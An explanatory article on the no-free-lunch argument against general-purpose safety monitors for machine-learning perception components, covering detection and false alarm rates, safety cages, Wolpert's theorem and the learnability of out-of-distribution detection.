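# The no-free-lunch argument against general-purpose safety monitors for machine learning

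## What is a safety monitor, and what would a general-purpose one be?

A safety monitor is a component that checks a machine-learning (ML) component while it runs and triggers a safe response when it classifies an output as untrustworthy or dangerous. Engineers add monitors because they cannot prove in advance that a learned component will work safely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives four reasons: a network learns from examples and has no written specification, its workings are hard to trace, nobody can test it on every image a camera might deliver, and it can be wrong with high confidence. The no-free-lunch argument holds that no single monitor can catch the failures of every learned system at a tolerable rate of false alarms, so each system needs a monitor built for its own task, model and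 hazards. The name comes from a family of theorems in learning theory that the argument relies on.

In a car with an automatic emergency brake, for example, a camera delivers an image x, and a neural network f produces an output f(x) that says whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. A monitor m reads the same image, the network's output, the activity inside the network, or some other sensor, and returns an alarm (m = 1) or no alarm (m = 0). An alarm means that the car should not rely on the network's output at that moment, whether or not there is a pedestrian. It activates a fallback that the designers have decided is safe without that output, such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over.

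Safety monitors are older than neural networks and go by several names, including safety kernels, safety managers and safety bags. The older kind checks a rule written by an expert. For a factory robot, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, the rule can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle on a laser scanner. This approach does not work for the car, which must stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, so a rule that relies on it would have to stop the car for everything. The car uses a camera network because nothing simpler can do the job, so the monitor has no simple second source to check the network against. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to monitors that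 learn from data.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. The detection rate is the share of the component's errors that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the monitor flags:

detection rate = P(m = 1 | f(x) is wrong)

false alarm rate = P(m = 1 | f(x) is right)

Some authors call the detection rate "recall" or "coverage". "False alarm" can be confusing because some authors use it for the share of alarms that are mistaken, a different quantity that depends on how often the component errs.

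The detection rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together. A monitor that always raises the alarm detects 100 per cent of the pedestrian network's errors, but its false alarm rate is also 100 per cent, so the car could never drive. A monitor that never raises the alarm scores zero on both. If a monitor ignores the image and raises the alarm at random with probability p, both rates equal p, because its alarms are unrelated to whether the network is right. Any monitor can therefore reach a high detection rate if enough false alarms are allowed, and only the gap between the two rates shows how well its alarms track the network's errors.

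How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the system. If a car's camera takes thirty frames a second and every alarm triggers braking, a false alarm rate of one per cent means an unneeded braking command about every three seconds. False alarms reduce what safety engineers call availability, the system's readiness to deliver its service.

Tuning a monitor can unintentionally produce one that always raises an alarm, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) found in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* Most monitors give each image a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Dang and colleagues set thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers, against nine kinds of threat and with four ways of assembling the tuning data, for a total of 864 experiments. They first chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, a common measure that takes the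 harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image. They attribute this to imbalanced data. If four fifths of the tuning images are errors, for example, flagging every image catches all the errors and is right four times in five, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. A monitor that flags only some images may well score lower.

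Other measures avoid this problem. Dang and colleagues next tried the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that pass without an alarm. This is zero for a monitor that flags everything. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. It is zero for any monitor that gives the same answer every time. Plain accuracy would be a poor choice for the opposite reason. If the network is right 99 times in 100, a monitor that never raises the alarm is 99 per cent accurate.

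Even with a good measure, someone still has to find the right threshold. Researchers usually report an average over all possible thresholds. Dang and colleagues point out that a high average shows that a good threshold exists, but not that anyone can find it before the system faces its real threats.

### What a monitor can watch for

A monitor for the pedestrian network can look for trouble in three places, and they overlap less than one would expect.

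A monitor can watch for departures from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Suppose the maker has released the emergency brake for daylight only. A pedestrian who crosses at midnight is then outside the ODD, even if the network detects her correctly. A monitor can check this with a clock or a light sensor and a written rule, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. Engineers can also estimate what share of out-of-scope cases a rule will catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a component intended for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended scope happen because the vehicle has left the country, and a position check detects this 99 times in 100, the check alone catches 49.5 per cent of the out-of-scope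 cases.

A monitor can also check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer pictures and then has to detect people in winter clothes. Researchers call this a semantic shift because the content of the scene has changed. In a covariate shift, such as noise from a failing sensor, the picture changes but its content stays the same. The kind of shift a monitor needs to detect affects its design. For a network that finds runways during landing, Dario and colleagues built an OOD monitor that measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges and flags values at the extremes of the training data. Such a monitor should detect a washed-out picture but would very probably miss a change from summer to winter clothes.

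*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* explains that developers of a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs can measure its false alarm rate on familiar data, but cannot put an absolute figure on its detection rate because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

The remaining target is the error itself. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct. If Ω(x) is the true answer for x, the scope is

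D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

and everything else is out of model scope. A woman in a T-shirt crosses a sunny street, in a scene much like thousands in the training data, and the network misses her: that image is inside the ODD and in distribution, and it is out of model scope. The perfect monitor for f gives an alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f. Nobody can build it directly, since that would require knowing the true answer for every image, but it fixes what the detection rate and the false alarm rate are measuring.

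Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and sometimes a poor one. Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test pictures in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4 per cent at the first step and 37.9 per cent at the last. If a monitor treats the first-step pictures as out of distribution and flags them all, about four in five of its alarms are for correct outputs. If it treats them as in distribution and accepts them all, it misses the errors, which are about three times as common as on the originals. The ODD does not match the training data exactly either. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the ODD they had written for the task, and only about 64 per cent lay inside it.

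Papers use these terms differently. Dario and colleagues apply "OOD" only to inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD), which is narrower than the common meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features on which the network's output stage relies, whether or not the output is wrong. The no-free-lunch argument is about catching failures, so Guérin's definition is the relevant one.

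### The phrase "safety cage"

The argument's alternative to a general monitor is often called a safety cage, a term that has had at least three meanings. In control engineering, it means limits on what a controller may do. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, by Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, traces such limits to robotics and aerospace, and credits Heckemann and co-workers with suggesting them for learning systems in cars. The cage in that paper imposes a minimum level of braking when the car gets dangerously close to the one ahead. It checks only whether the action is dangerous, not whether the network has made a mistake.

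Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, applies the cage to the network's inputs instead of its actions. His "supervisor, or safety cage" rejects predictions on data too far from the training data. He distinguishes it from a monitor, which he defines as only observing, without the power to act. Ferreira and colleagues do not keep that distinction, and their monitors trigger corrective actions.

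At SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, Johnsen and Remonato used "safety cage" as the name of a specific method. Their 2024 paper, *SafetyCage*, presents a detector of misclassifications that records how a network's neurons respond to training images it classified correctly, then flags a new image if the responses to it are far from that record. They chose the name because the method sits around a classifier and does not use its particular architecture. A year later, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues extended the name to a whole procedure in which the detector flags a prediction and a person then examines it, for instance by looking at similar cases that the model previously got wrong. The phrase has since spread to language models. Packt's *Developing safety cages to prevent models from breaking the entire system*, part of a programming textbook, applies it to checks on a model's inputs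 and outputs.

For the purposes of the no-free-lunch argument, a safety cage is a monitor, together with the limits it enforces, that engineers build around one particular ML component and its hazards. Kuutti's cage fits this definition, but SINTEF's detector does not. Its makers offer it for any existing feed-forward network (one in which signals run only from input to output), and it contains no information about what could go wrong in the world if the classifier errs. It is a candidate for the general-purpose monitor that the argument is directed against, or at least for one version of it.

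### Three claims under one name

"General-purpose monitor" suggests a monitor that works on many systems without knowledge of their tasks or hazards. But people who defend or attack the idea may have quite different claims in mind, and the argument does not apply equally to all of them. A monitoring method is different from a fitted monitor, which is the result of training the method and setting its threshold for one system. Dang and colleagues applied four methods to each combination of three datasets and two network designs, producing 24 fitted monitors.

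The strongest claim for a general-purpose monitor is that, once fitted, it could serve every system unchanged. No monitor could do this perfectly. Suppose two carmakers buy the same pedestrian-detection network. In one car, a person pushing a bicycle should count as a pedestrian, but in the other, a separate function handles anyone with a bicycle, so the network's output "pedestrian" is an error. Given the same image, the network's internal computation and output are the same in both cars, so an identical monitor must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. Changing the network can also change which monitor is needed, even if the task stays the same. Guérin and colleagues observe that a network with a different design or different weights will probably have a different scope, and hence a different perfect monitor. A shared monitor may still be useful, but how far it falls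 short of perfect depends on how often the systems require different verdicts.

A much weaker claim is that one method can be refitted to each system. Johnsen and Remonato claim this for their detector. Their method takes a trained network and a set of examples that the network classified correctly, and produces a monitor for that network. In the case of the two carmakers, refitting could repair the fault, because each maker's labelled examples would show how to treat the person with the bicycle. Many methods can plainly be refitted in this way, but that doesn't mean the resulting monitors are any good.

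Finally, the evidence so far weighs against the claim that one method is best on every system, which would let engineers stop comparing methods if it were true. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a software tool for designing and comparing monitors, reports hardly any common pattern in how its monitors ranked across different kinds of unfamiliar input, even on a single small network that reads handwritten digits. Tuning a monitor to catch one kind also changed how well it caught the others.

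The no-free-lunch argument directly challenges the claim that one method is best. By the theorem behind it, roughly, no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over every possible task. The argument also applies to a single fitted monitor, because a monitor that is never refitted is a method that ignores the new system's data. It doesn't rule out a method that is refitted to each system, since the theorem shows at most that the resulting monitor comes with no guarantee.

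The theorem applies only if "every system" means every possible system, and engineers do not build every possible system. If real tasks have enough in common, one method could do well on all of them without contradicting the theorem. The argument's conclusion also goes beyond refitting a monitor to each system. A refitted detector has learned about one network and its data, while a safety cage also accounts for the hazards, such as what happens to the pedestrian if the car does not brake. Someone who accepts that monitors must be refitted could still think a standard procedure is enough, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the cage.

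No known publication explicitly states the no-free-lunch argument about monitors. The abstract of *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), which covers SINTEF's later detector, advertises a gain in "flexibility and applicability" but contains no argument against general monitors. Guérin's remark about different networks and *Monitizer*'s advice to choose a monitor for the setting at hand come closer, though neither is a claim of impossibility. One has to assemble the argument from theorems about learning in general and experiments on particular monitors, most of which were produced for other purposes.

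## What does the no-free-lunch theorem say about detecting errors?

The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning from examples. It covers safety monitors because a monitor is a classifier that sorts a network's outputs into right and wrong. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. Cullen Schaffer had published a similar result in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", under which an algorithm loses as much accuracy on some problems as it gains on others.

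### The theorem for supervised learning

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives correctly labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling other inputs. According to the theorem, every algorithm is only as accurate as random guessing on inputs outside the examples, when accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels. A target t assigns the correct label t(x) to each input x. An algorithm A receives the correct labels for some of the inputs and returns a rule h. Let U be the set of remaining inputs. The algorithm's error on the target t is the share of U that h labels wrongly:

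L(A, t) = |{x in U : h(x) ≠ t(x)}| / |U|

There are |Y|^|X| possible targets. For every algorithm A,

average of L(A, t) over all targets t = 1 − 1/|Y|

With two labels, the average error is 1/2.

To prove this, we group the targets by the labels they give to the training inputs, and consider any input x in U. Within one group the algorithm receives the same data, so it returns the same rule and the same answer h(x). But the targets in the group take every possible value at x equally often, because a target's label at x doesn't depend on its labels for the training inputs. So h(x) is right for exactly 1/|Y| of the targets in the group. This holds for every algorithm, every group and every x in U.

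The theorem depends on four premises. First, the number of possible inputs is finite. This holds for a digital camera, since a picture with finitely many pixels and brightness levels can take only finitely many forms. Second, only unseen inputs count, because otherwise an algorithm would get credit for repeating its training examples. This excludes very little for a camera, since hardly any new frame matches a training image pixel for pixel. Third, all targets carry equal weight, which is the premise critics attack. Fourth, all mistakes count equally, which is a strange premise for anyone concerned with safety.

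*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with an algorithm that predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So the algorithms have the same spread of results as well as the same average.

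Wolpert and William Macready published a separate no-free-lunch theorem about optimisation in 1997. A search algorithm picks inputs one after another and evaluates a function at each, looking for a low value, such as a short route for a travelling salesman. All search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a search algorithm keeps adding to its data, while a learning algorithm estimates the whole function from a fixed set of data. The optimisation theorem would apply to a test engineer searching a simulator for scenes where a network fails. A monitor has to judge whatever scene arrives, so the learning theorem is the relevant one.

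### From classifiers to monitors

To apply the theorem, fix a network f and record where it errs. With Ω(x) as the true answer for x, define

e(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ Ω(x), and e(x) = 0 otherwise

Let e be the error pattern of f. The inputs where e is 0 make up the network's scope, as Guérin and colleagues define it. A monitor m is right at x when m(x) = e(x), so a missed error and a false alarm each count as one mistake. Using the activity inside the network makes no difference, since the image determines that activity for a fixed network. If the monitor has a second sensor, x can stand for the image and the sensor reading together.

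Engineers train the monitor on examples for which they know whether the network was right. Suppose n inputs remain unseen. The network could be right or wrong on each, which gives 2^n possible error patterns. The network errs on any given input in half of these patterns, so whichever verdict the monitor gives for that input is right in half of them. Every monitor is therefore right on n/2 of the unseen inputs, averaged over all the patterns.

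Wolpert's theorem averages over true answers, while the argument about monitors averages over error patterns. For a network that answers yes or no, the two averages are the same, because each error pattern comes from exactly one set of true answers. With ten possible answers, they differ. Averaged over all sets of true answers, the network is then wrong on nine inputs in ten, so a monitor that always raises the alarm is right nine times in ten. This hardly counts as success, because its alarms are still unrelated to where the errors fall.

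The transfer also applies only to monitors that generalise from examples. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that when a system has no clear safety specification, a monitor has to predict from samples whether an input is safe. The designers of the factory robot's braking-distance rule specified it directly instead of having a monitor learn it from examples, so the theorem places no limit on that rule, though the rule can still be wrong.

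### An example with three images

Suppose three images remain unseen, one taken by day, one at dusk and one at night. The table lists the eight possible error patterns and, for each pattern, the number of images on which each of three monitors is right. One monitor never raises the alarm, one always does, and one raises it only for the night image.

| Images on which the network errs | Never-alarm | Always-alarm | Night-alarm |
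|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Night | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dusk | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dusk and night | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Day and night | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Day and dusk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average over all eight patterns** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average if there is at most one error** | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| **Average if only the night image can be an error** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

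Over all eight patterns the monitors tie at 1.5, and each column contains the same numbers in a different order, as with the oatmeal.

Now suppose the engineers know that the network errs on at most one of the three images, which leaves the first four patterns. Never-alarm averages 2.25 correct verdicts and always-alarm 0.75. The monitors haven't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the network. The engineers now know that errors are rare, but not which images are more likely to have them. Never-alarm scores best without catching any errors. The night-alarm monitor does no better than chance, because it catches the error in one of the three patterns that contain one and flags a third of the correct outputs on average.

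If they learn that only the night image can be an error, two error patterns remain. The night-alarm monitor now catches every error, with an average false alarm rate of one sixth, while the never-alarm monitor still catches none. Yet both monitors classify 2.5 of the three images correctly on average, so accuracy gives a carmaker no reason to choose the night-alarm monitor, even though it is the only one that protects the pedestrian.

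The example extends to a monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor flags k of the n unseen inputs, and the network makes a fixed number of errors, with every placement of those errors equally likely. Each error lands on a flagged input with probability k/n, and so does each correct output. The detection rate and the false alarm rate therefore both average k/n, the same as if the monitor had flagged k inputs at random. This holds whether the network errs on half of its inputs or on one in a thousand. Without information about where the errors fall, the two rates cannot differ on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a related result, that all algorithms remain equal in accuracy under some non-uniform weightings of the targets, provided these keep a certain symmetry.

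Lattimore and Hutter mention an earlier objection to the theorem, that in practice one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. If a missed error is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, then averaged over all error patterns, staying silent on an input does a hundred times as much harm as raising the alarm, so monitors are no longer equal. But the best monitor by this measure always raises the alarm, and with it the car could never drive. Among monitors that raise the same number of alarms, the average harm from mistakes is still the same, wherever they raise them.

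### The objection to the uniform average

Real error patterns do not resemble a uniform draw from all possible patterns. If all patterns were equally likely, a network would err on about half of its unseen inputs, too many for use in a car. Its errors would have no connection with light, weather or distance, or with one another. If it missed a pedestrian in one frame, it would have an even chance of detecting her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Real errors cluster under certain conditions. For example, the image classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested became steadily less accurate as they brightened its pictures, so brightness alone would give some information about where its errors lie.

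Rao and colleagues made the general form of this objection in 1995. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain it, averaging uniformly over targets amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from examples. However many one has seen, the best guess for the next label is still fifty-fifty. Learning is by definition impossible in such a world, so all learning algorithms are equally bad there. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that, under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. The web explainer *what are the no free lunch theorems* makes the same point about artificial general intelligence, which would have to perform well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure.

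The objection is stronger for monitors because the pedestrian network is a learned classifier too. If the uniform average described the world accurately, the network could not have learned to find pedestrians, and there would be nothing to monitor. Anyone who takes the theorem to show that monitors must fail has to explain why the network does not fail for the same reason.

Lattimore and Hutter take the objection further and defend a general-purpose algorithm. Scientists prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Algorithmic information theory makes this precise by measuring the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. If targets are weighted by simplicity in this way, algorithms no longer all have the same average error. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under this weighting, some algorithm has an average error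 below 1/2 on sufficiently large problems. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how far below 1/2 the error is. They also describe an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples, and argue that it does well on any structured problem, given good training data. However, no computer can run this algorithm exactly, because no program can compute this measure of complexity in general.

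Their condition about training data matters for monitors. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. The algorithm receives the labels of the first eight inputs, which are all 0. The simplest consistent rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If the labeled inputs had been chosen by coin toss, the algorithm would very likely have found the true rule. If the first digit stands for day or night and the label for whether the network errs, the example describes a monitor trained only on daytime images. It never raises the alarm, so it misses every error at night, even though the true pattern is simple and the algorithm prefers simple rules.

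### Wolpert's reply, and what others make of it

Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. He does not claim that the world is uniform, and he denies that the theorems are a reason to believe it is. He replies to the critics that a non-uniform world helps an algorithm only if it is non-uniform in a way that favours that algorithm.

He expresses this with a formula in which performance depends on how well two things line up: the algorithm's guesses and the distribution of targets in the world. For a monitor the idea fits on one line. Let p be the probability that the network errs at an unseen input x, given everything the engineers know, and let q be the probability that the monitor raises the alarm there, with the two events otherwise independent. The probability that the monitor is right at x is

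qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)(p − 1/2)

If p is 1/2, the last term vanishes and the monitor's design is irrelevant, which is the no-free-lunch case. If p is anything else, the monitor does better than a coin flip only when it favors the more likely answer, and it does worse when it favors the less likely one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert tried to prove too much in 1996. He argued that, across all possible distributions over targets, algorithm A beats algorithm B under as many distributions as B beats A, so anyone who prefers A must justify that preference. They answer that counting all distributions equally is the uniform assumption again, applied to distributions instead of targets, and that Wolpert owed a justification for it. They also doubt that it makes sense to suppose there is an objective distribution over learning problems. This doubt seems right, because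 a monitor's developer only needs reasons to expect a certain pattern of errors in one particular network, not a theory of how error patterns are distributed in general.

A weaker version of the theorem doesn't require averaging over problems. It says that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly but another such algorithm does well. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version with numbers. For every algorithm, there is a target that some rule fits perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a 10% chance of an error rate of 10% or more. Applied to monitors, this means that for every method that learns only from examples, there is some error pattern that it would fail to learn and another method would catch.

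In the argument that Sterkenburg and Grünwald sketch, the second algorithm succeeds because it always outputs the correct answer for the problem in question and ignores the data. The corresponding monitor would be hard-wired to a single network's errors. Such a monitor exists for every network, in the sense that some table of alarms is correct. But nobody could pick it out without knowing the errors in advance, so the theorem does not help anyone build it.

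### The assumption behind a working monitor

The theorem therefore shows that a monitor works only if some assumption about the network's errors is true, or close enough to true, not that real monitors fail. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) makes this explicit by including a set of assumptions about the possible worlds in its notation. The no-free-lunch theorem is the case in which that set is empty. A developer who offers a monitor should be able to write down the assumptions it depends on.

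A monitor that flags unfamiliar images depends on the assumption that errors mostly occur on such images. That assumption fails for the woman in a T-shirt on a sunny street. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) present SPROUT, a monitor that depends instead on uncertainty differing between right and wrong predictions. SPROUT computes several measures of a prediction's uncertainty and rejects the prediction when they suggest it is wrong. Khokhar and colleagues designed it for any classification task on tables or images, and report that it rejected a significant share of wrong predictions across 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers. But they also cite a finding that certain networks give high-confidence answers almost everywhere far from their training data. For those networks, a measure that relies on the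 network's own confidence would fail on the inputs where a monitor is most needed.

These two monitors do not need to share an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober about David Hume's argument that all learning from experience presupposes the uniformity of nature. Even if every inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that all inferences need the same one. Local assumptions are at least easier to examine. An engineer can check whether a network's errors increase after dark, but has no obvious way to check whether nature is uniform. Each local assumption still needs support, which needs support in turn, so the sceptical problem remains, but it becomes the ordinary problem of engineering evidence.

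If a monitor passes twenty held-out tests in a row, that is strong evidence that the errors follow a pattern it has captured, because a monitor whose verdicts each had an even chance of being right would do so only about once in a million times. Wolpert would still object to engineers using such tests to avoid naming an assumption. He imagines one scientist who chooses the learning algorithm that did best on held-out data and another who chooses the one that did worst. Averaged over all targets, the second does as well as the first. The automatic selection in *Monitizer*, which returns the monitor that scored best in its evaluation, would then have no formal advantage over a tool that returned the worst.

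Nobody would use the second tool, and Wolpert does not suggest it. He says that scientists' trust in held-out tests reflects a belief about the world that is hard to express mathematically. For monitors, much of that belief is fairly easy to put in words, namely that future images will resemble the test images. Twenty correct verdicts on summer streets are good evidence about summer streets but much weaker evidence about winter ones. Dang and colleagues compared four ways of assembling tuning data, each based on a different assumption about what engineers know of the threats the monitor will meet. A developer who chooses among them is also choosing an assumption, even if nobody writes it down.

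The theorem requires assumptions such as a failure model, which is an account of how a component goes wrong, but these are difficult to write down in practice. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners who found monitors hard to specify, partly because they could not produce failure models for machine learning. They also had trouble finding suitable conditions for a monitor to check. This difficulty affects advocates of safety cages as much as anyone, because a cage built around a wrong account of the network's failures has no better guarantee than a general monitor.

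### What this means for the three claims

The theorem counts most strongly against the claim that a single fitted monitor could serve every system unchanged. Such a monitor has no examples from the new system, so all of that system's inputs count as unseen, and on average over all error patterns it is right on half of them. Even without averaging, if the error patterns of the two carmakers with the same pedestrian network differ on d images, a shared monitor makes at least d mistakes across the two cars. Neither this count nor Wolpert's theorem indicates how large d is for two real cars.

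The claim that one method is best on every possible system is also false. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) pictures each classifier as a curve of its performance across all possible distributions of data. The curve of a general-purpose classifier encloses the same area as any other. That picture depends on the uniform average, but the weaker statement about blind spots is enough to rule out a method that is always at least as good as the rest. Methods can still be usefully compared. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on prediction problems in which some algorithms succeed everywhere a rival does and in further cases too, although for each of these algorithms there is a still better one. Experiments are needed to find out whether one monitoring method is best on the systems people actually build. In the tests with *Monitizer*, the GradNorm method ranked first at detecting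 images with added noise but last, with a score of zero, at detecting images with inverted colours.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't refute the claim that one method can be refitted to each system. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main distinction, between algorithms that take only data and algorithms that also take a model, helps explain why. An algorithm that takes only data must have a built-in assumption, which is the same wherever engineers use it, and the theorems limit algorithms of this kind. Many standard algorithms also take a model that states what the user assumes about the problem at hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's clearest example is Bayesian learning, whose updating rule is the same everywhere but yields nothing until someone supplies a prior distribution. Learning theorists can prove that an algorithm of this kind does well relative to the model it receives, and the user is responsible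 for the model.

Johnsen and Remonato's detector is close to the first kind. It learns from each network's own examples, but it relies on the fixed assumption that wrong outputs come with unusual neuron responses, so there must be possible networks for which it fails and another method would work. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (2025) offers a safety method for use across domains, with experiments in production planning, reinforcement learning and language generation, and a proof that it guarantees probabilistic safety "under mild conditions". The theorem doesn't contradict that proof, because the proof assumes those conditions, and someone has to check that they hold in each new application.

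A procedure for building safety cages is a general method of the second kind. It takes labelled examples and the engineers' account of where the network errs and what those errors could cause, and it produces a different monitor for each system. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject a reusable procedure that uses such an account. However, following the procedure does not protect the monitor from mistakes in the account. If the network in the three-image example also errs at dusk, the night-alarm monitor will miss those errors.

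## Can a monitor recognise every unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the most common candidate for a general-purpose monitor because it seems to require only the training data. The carmaker can train a detector on the same street images it used to train its pedestrian network, then have it flag any image unlike them, without anyone writing a failure model. This approach works only if a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs without training on any examples of them, and if most of the network's errors occur on such inputs.

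### The learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. In a slightly simplified version of their problem, the algorithm receives n inputs drawn at random from a distribution D_in and returns a monitor m. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from another distribution, D_out, and the rest from D_in. The algorithm receives no examples from D_out, and nobody tells it α. The monitor can make two kinds of mistake:

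R_in(m) = P(m = 1 | x comes from D_in)

R_out(m) = P(m = 0 | x comes from D_out)

Its overall error is

R_α(m) = (1 − α) R_in(m) + α R_out(m)

These rates measure how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They don't depend on whether the network's output is right, so they differ from the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

A "case" here is a pair of distributions and a share α. OOD detection is learnable for a set of cases if some algorithm, given enough familiar inputs, comes as close as we like to the lowest error any allowed monitor could reach, and if the same number of inputs is enough for every case in the set. Ordinary supervised learning can meet this standard for all distributions at once if the family of allowed rules is limited enough. It has the advantage that its test inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs.

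### An example with intervals

Suppose each input is a single number and the familiar inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1]. A monitor that flags exactly the numbers outside this interval never flags a familiar input. It flags all the unfamiliar inputs if they are spread evenly over [2, 3], but only the half above 1 if they are spread evenly over [0.5, 1.5].

A stricter monitor could flag everything above 0.5. It would catch all the unfamiliar inputs from [0.5, 1.5], but it would also flag half of the familiar ones. Which monitor makes fewer mistakes depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are:

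| Share of unfamiliar inputs (α) | Error if the monitor accepts [0, 1] | Error if it flags everything above 0.5 | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The training data are the same in every row, and would be the same if the unfamiliar inputs came from [2, 3]. An algorithm that learns only from familiar inputs therefore has no basis for choosing different monitors in different situations. Collecting more training data doesn't help, because it only locates the ends of [0, 1] more precisely.

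Two distributions of camera images overlap when the same picture could come from either. If the training images are from summer and the unfamiliar ones from winter, a picture of an empty street on a mild, dry day could be from either season.

### The impossibility theorem

Fang and colleagues generalise the example with what they call the linear condition. For every α from 0 up to but not including 1, it requires that

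lowest R_α(m) = (1 − α) × lowest R_in(m) + α × lowest R_out(m)

where each minimum is over all allowed monitors (strictly, each is an infimum). The right-hand side is the error one could reach with one monitor for the familiar inputs and a different one for the unfamiliar inputs. The condition holds when a single monitor can do as well as that pair, or come arbitrarily close.

The condition fails in the overlapping example. The right-hand side is zero because a monitor that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. The left-hand side is half of α or half of 1 − α, whichever is smaller, so it is 0.25 when α is 0.5. If the unfamiliar inputs come from [2, 3] instead, both sides are zero and the condition holds.

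Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable without this condition when α is unknown. The algorithm returns the same monitor whatever α is, so its expected error plotted against α is a straight line. In the overlapping example, the lowest possible error rises until α reaches one half and then falls, so no straight line can match it. They found the same mismatch when they trained an existing detector on 15,000 to 25,000 examples with overlapping distributions.

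They use this condition to prove that overlap can make OOD detection unlearnable. Suppose that D_in and D_out overlap in at least one case. Suppose also that some allowed monitor makes practically no mistakes on familiar inputs, and that some allowed monitor, possibly a different one, makes practically none on unfamiliar inputs. Then OOD detection is not learnable for any set that contains this case with every possible α. The assumption about monitors is weak, because it holds whenever the allowed monitors include one that accepts every input and one that flags every input.

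Their main impossibility theorem shows that OOD detection is not learnable over the set of all possible cases if the allowed monitors divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in at least two different ways. With only one division available, there would be nothing to learn. The theorem is a worst-case result, whereas Wolpert's averages over all possible tasks, so the objection that the real world is not uniform does not apply to it. However, a developer can avoid the result by ruling out the bad cases.

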